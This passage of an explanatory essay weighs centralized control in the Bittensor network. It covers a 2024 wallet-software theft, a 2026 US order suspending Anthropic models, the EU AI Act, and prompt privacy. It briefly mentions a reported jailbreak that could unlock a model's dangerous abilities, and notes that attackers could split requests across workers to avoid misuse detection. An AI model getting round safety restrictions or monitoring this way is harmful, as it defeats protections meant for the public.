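The best evidence for Dare's broader claim about who leads the network is an essay Steeves published in June 2026, summarized in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*. Steeves acknowledged that Bittensor isn't decentralized in the way Bitcoin is, and that he and a small group of trusted engineers set its direction. He argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions and that decentralizing too early would preserve a mediocre design. The essay doesn't support the accusation that he used administrative powers to punish Covenant.

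Steeves expects to give up central control by about December 2027. Before then, he wants to exclude teams that take money from the network without contributing to it. Somebody will have to decide which teams these are, and excluded teams can't appeal to a vote of token holders until the planned voting system is running.

### Thirty-five minutes to stop a theft

Central control can also protect users. In May 2024, an attacker uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public site for downloading Python programs. According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), the attacker used leaked login details. The program looked genuine but sent users' secret keys to the attacker.

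The attacker began emptying accounts at 7:06 p.m. UTC on July 2. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that the Opentensor Foundation noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes later. After another 15 minutes, it put the computers that write the ledger behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. By then, the attacker had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth roughly $8 million.

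The halt prevented further transfers from accounts whose keys the attacker already had. We don't know how much money it saved, because the reports don't include the amount left in those accounts. The halt also stopped everyone else from moving their tokens for at least 35 hours. Because the foundation ran the approved computers, it could act without waiting for a vote. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* contrasted the halt with the project's promise that "no single entity is a sole authority".

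Stopping a network without an emergency switch would have required persuading many independent operators to shut down their machines while the theft continued. But the attacker also took advantage of centralization, because many users downloaded the same software from the same place. This happened again in March 2026. The security company StepSecurity found a harmful version of Bittensor's wallet software on PyPI, where it had been available for about 55 hours, judging by the upload and removal times. Spreading the stake more widely wouldn't have prevented either attack.

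### A government order and a closed model

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

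The government was concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safety restrictions. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reports that Amazon had found a method that it said could give Fable the more dangerous abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

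The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls its breadth unprecedented. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). About 100 organizations had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier, but most customers had no access to either model for more than two weeks.

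Supporters of decentralized AI want to prevent this kind of dependence. Bittensor's filing with Blockworks presents the network as an alternative to models built by "a handful of corporations, and increasingly the sovereigns behind them".

A decentralized network couldn't have kept Fable 5 available, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters. It could have offered customers a publicly available model instead, and independent owners could have kept running that model even if its developer had withdrawn it. But the network must also survive such an order. A government could halt Bittensor's ledger and stop payments to workers if it could compel two of the network's keyholders or the foundation that runs the approved computers.

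### Withdrawing a dangerous model

If unjustified orders are hard to enforce against a service, justified ones will be too. Suppose researchers discover that a public model is unusually good at breaking into hospital computers. A company that hosts the model can switch it off the same day. But if 500 independent workers run it and 490 agree to delete it, the other ten will still offer it, and criminals can use any of them.

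Switching off a hosted service doesn't remove copies of a public model, which anyone with the right hardware can still run. A decentralized service makes the problem worse by paying workers to run the model for people who lack that hardware.

Misuse may also be harder to notice in a decentralized network. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. In a network, an attacker can spread requests among many workers, none of whom sees enough to recognize the pattern. The operator of a gateway could detect it by recording all requests, but would then have much of the power that decentralization was meant to remove.

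Bittensor's draft code of conduct forbids subnets from supporting crimes such as malware or child sexual abuse material. As the main penalty, evaluators give all their weight to the subnet owner's own key, and the network then destroys the workers' rewards. If evaluators with 60% of the stake do this, the consensus weight of every real worker falls to zero, and the other evaluators lose pay unless they do the same. But workers can continue if customers pay them directly. In March 2026, the draft still listed the method for reporting a violation as "TBD".

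The network ordinarily removes subnets based on token price, regardless of their conduct. When all places are taken and somebody registers a new subnet, the software deletes the existing subnet with the lowest average token price, exempting those less than about six months old. A subnet that makes money from illegal content could therefore keep its place as long as investors wanted its token.

Illegal output is easiest to remove if it was never stored on the ledger. A network can keep the text or image on an ordinary server and record only its hash on the ledger. The operator can then delete the file, though the hash remains. If the output itself is on the ledger, everyone who holds a copy of the ledger has to remove it, and the ledger was designed to make such changes difficult.

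Faulty evaluations are hard to correct because evaluators' pay depends on agreeing with each other. If a test rejects correct answers, evaluators who fix it may earn less than those who keep using it, until evaluators with at least half of the stake have switched.

### Who is responsible for a bad summary?

Suppose a worker in Brazil runs a public model, evaluators in three other countries approve its answers, and the operator of a German website sells the service. The service gives a publisher a summary that falsely accuses a real person of fraud. The worker ran the promised model, the evaluators followed the scoring rule, and the website's operator never saw the text.

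The European Union's AI Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system for its work. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU that offer AI there, according to the law firm Cooley.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks and document how the systems work, while deployers will have to follow the instructions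 and arrange human oversight.

Other duties already apply. The delay doesn't cover providers whose systems interact directly with people, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. These providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until December 2 to comply. New bans on certain AI-generated sexual content also took effect on December 2. The amendments give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

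The German website is probably the provider of the summary service, because it sells the service under its own name. The developer of the model may have separate duties as the model's provider. The publisher is a deployer. The worker's role is less clear, because the worker supplies computing power and may know nothing about the final product. The Act has no separate role for evaluators paid by a network.

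The website can meet the simpler duties by labeling its service and marking the summaries. It would have more trouble if it sold a system for sorting job applications after the high-risk rules begin to apply, because it would have to document and monitor software that runs on strangers' computers and that they might change without notice. Contracts with identified workers would help, but the network would no longer be open to everyone.

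If customers connect to workers directly through free software, there may be no obvious provider. The Act's definition can cover organizations that aren't companies, but an authority still has to find someone who can obey an order or pay a fine. Blockworks reports that Bittensor has no main operating company. It does have two foundations, and a September announcement by Bittensor Commons (2026) names Etienne Leroy as a director of the Opentensor Foundation. The foundations could argue that they only support general-purpose software and don't sell summaries. A regulator could reply that people who can pause the network have some responsibility for what it does.

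Identifying the provider also doesn't compensate the person the summary accused. Compensation depends mainly on other liability laws, and the website is easier to sue than an anonymous worker. A deposit large enough to discourage cheating on a 1-cent job wouldn't pay for a ruined reputation, and the network might have no reason to seize it, because the worker didn't cheat.

### Strangers who read the prompts

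Encryption can protect a prompt on its way to a worker, but the worker's computer normally has to decrypt it before the model can use it. Unless the computer has secure hardware, its owner can save the prompt. Centralized companies can keep prompts too, as Anthropic's 30-day rule shows, but their customers know which company has the data and can hold it to a contract.

Every evaluator that reruns the job also reads the manuscript, so a network that checks fewer jobs exposes prompts to fewer strangers but makes cheating harder to detect.

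Splitting the manuscript among workers limits how much each can steal, but makes some theft more likely. Suppose 2% of workers secretly save what they receive. If one random worker gets all 50 chapters, the whole manuscript has a 2% chance of leaking. If 50 random workers get one chapter each, the chance that at least one chapter leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This may be a good trade-off for a novel, but not for 50 patients' medical records, where each leak harms somebody.

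A hospital can't simply accept the risk of a leak on its patients' behalf, as a publisher can for its own manuscript. European privacy law generally requires an organization to have a contract with anyone who processes personal data for it, and restricts transfers of that data to other countries. The hospital can't meet these requirements if it doesn't know who the worker is or where the computer is. Removing names before sending the records reduces the risk, but a rare illness and a hometown may still be enough to identify a patient.
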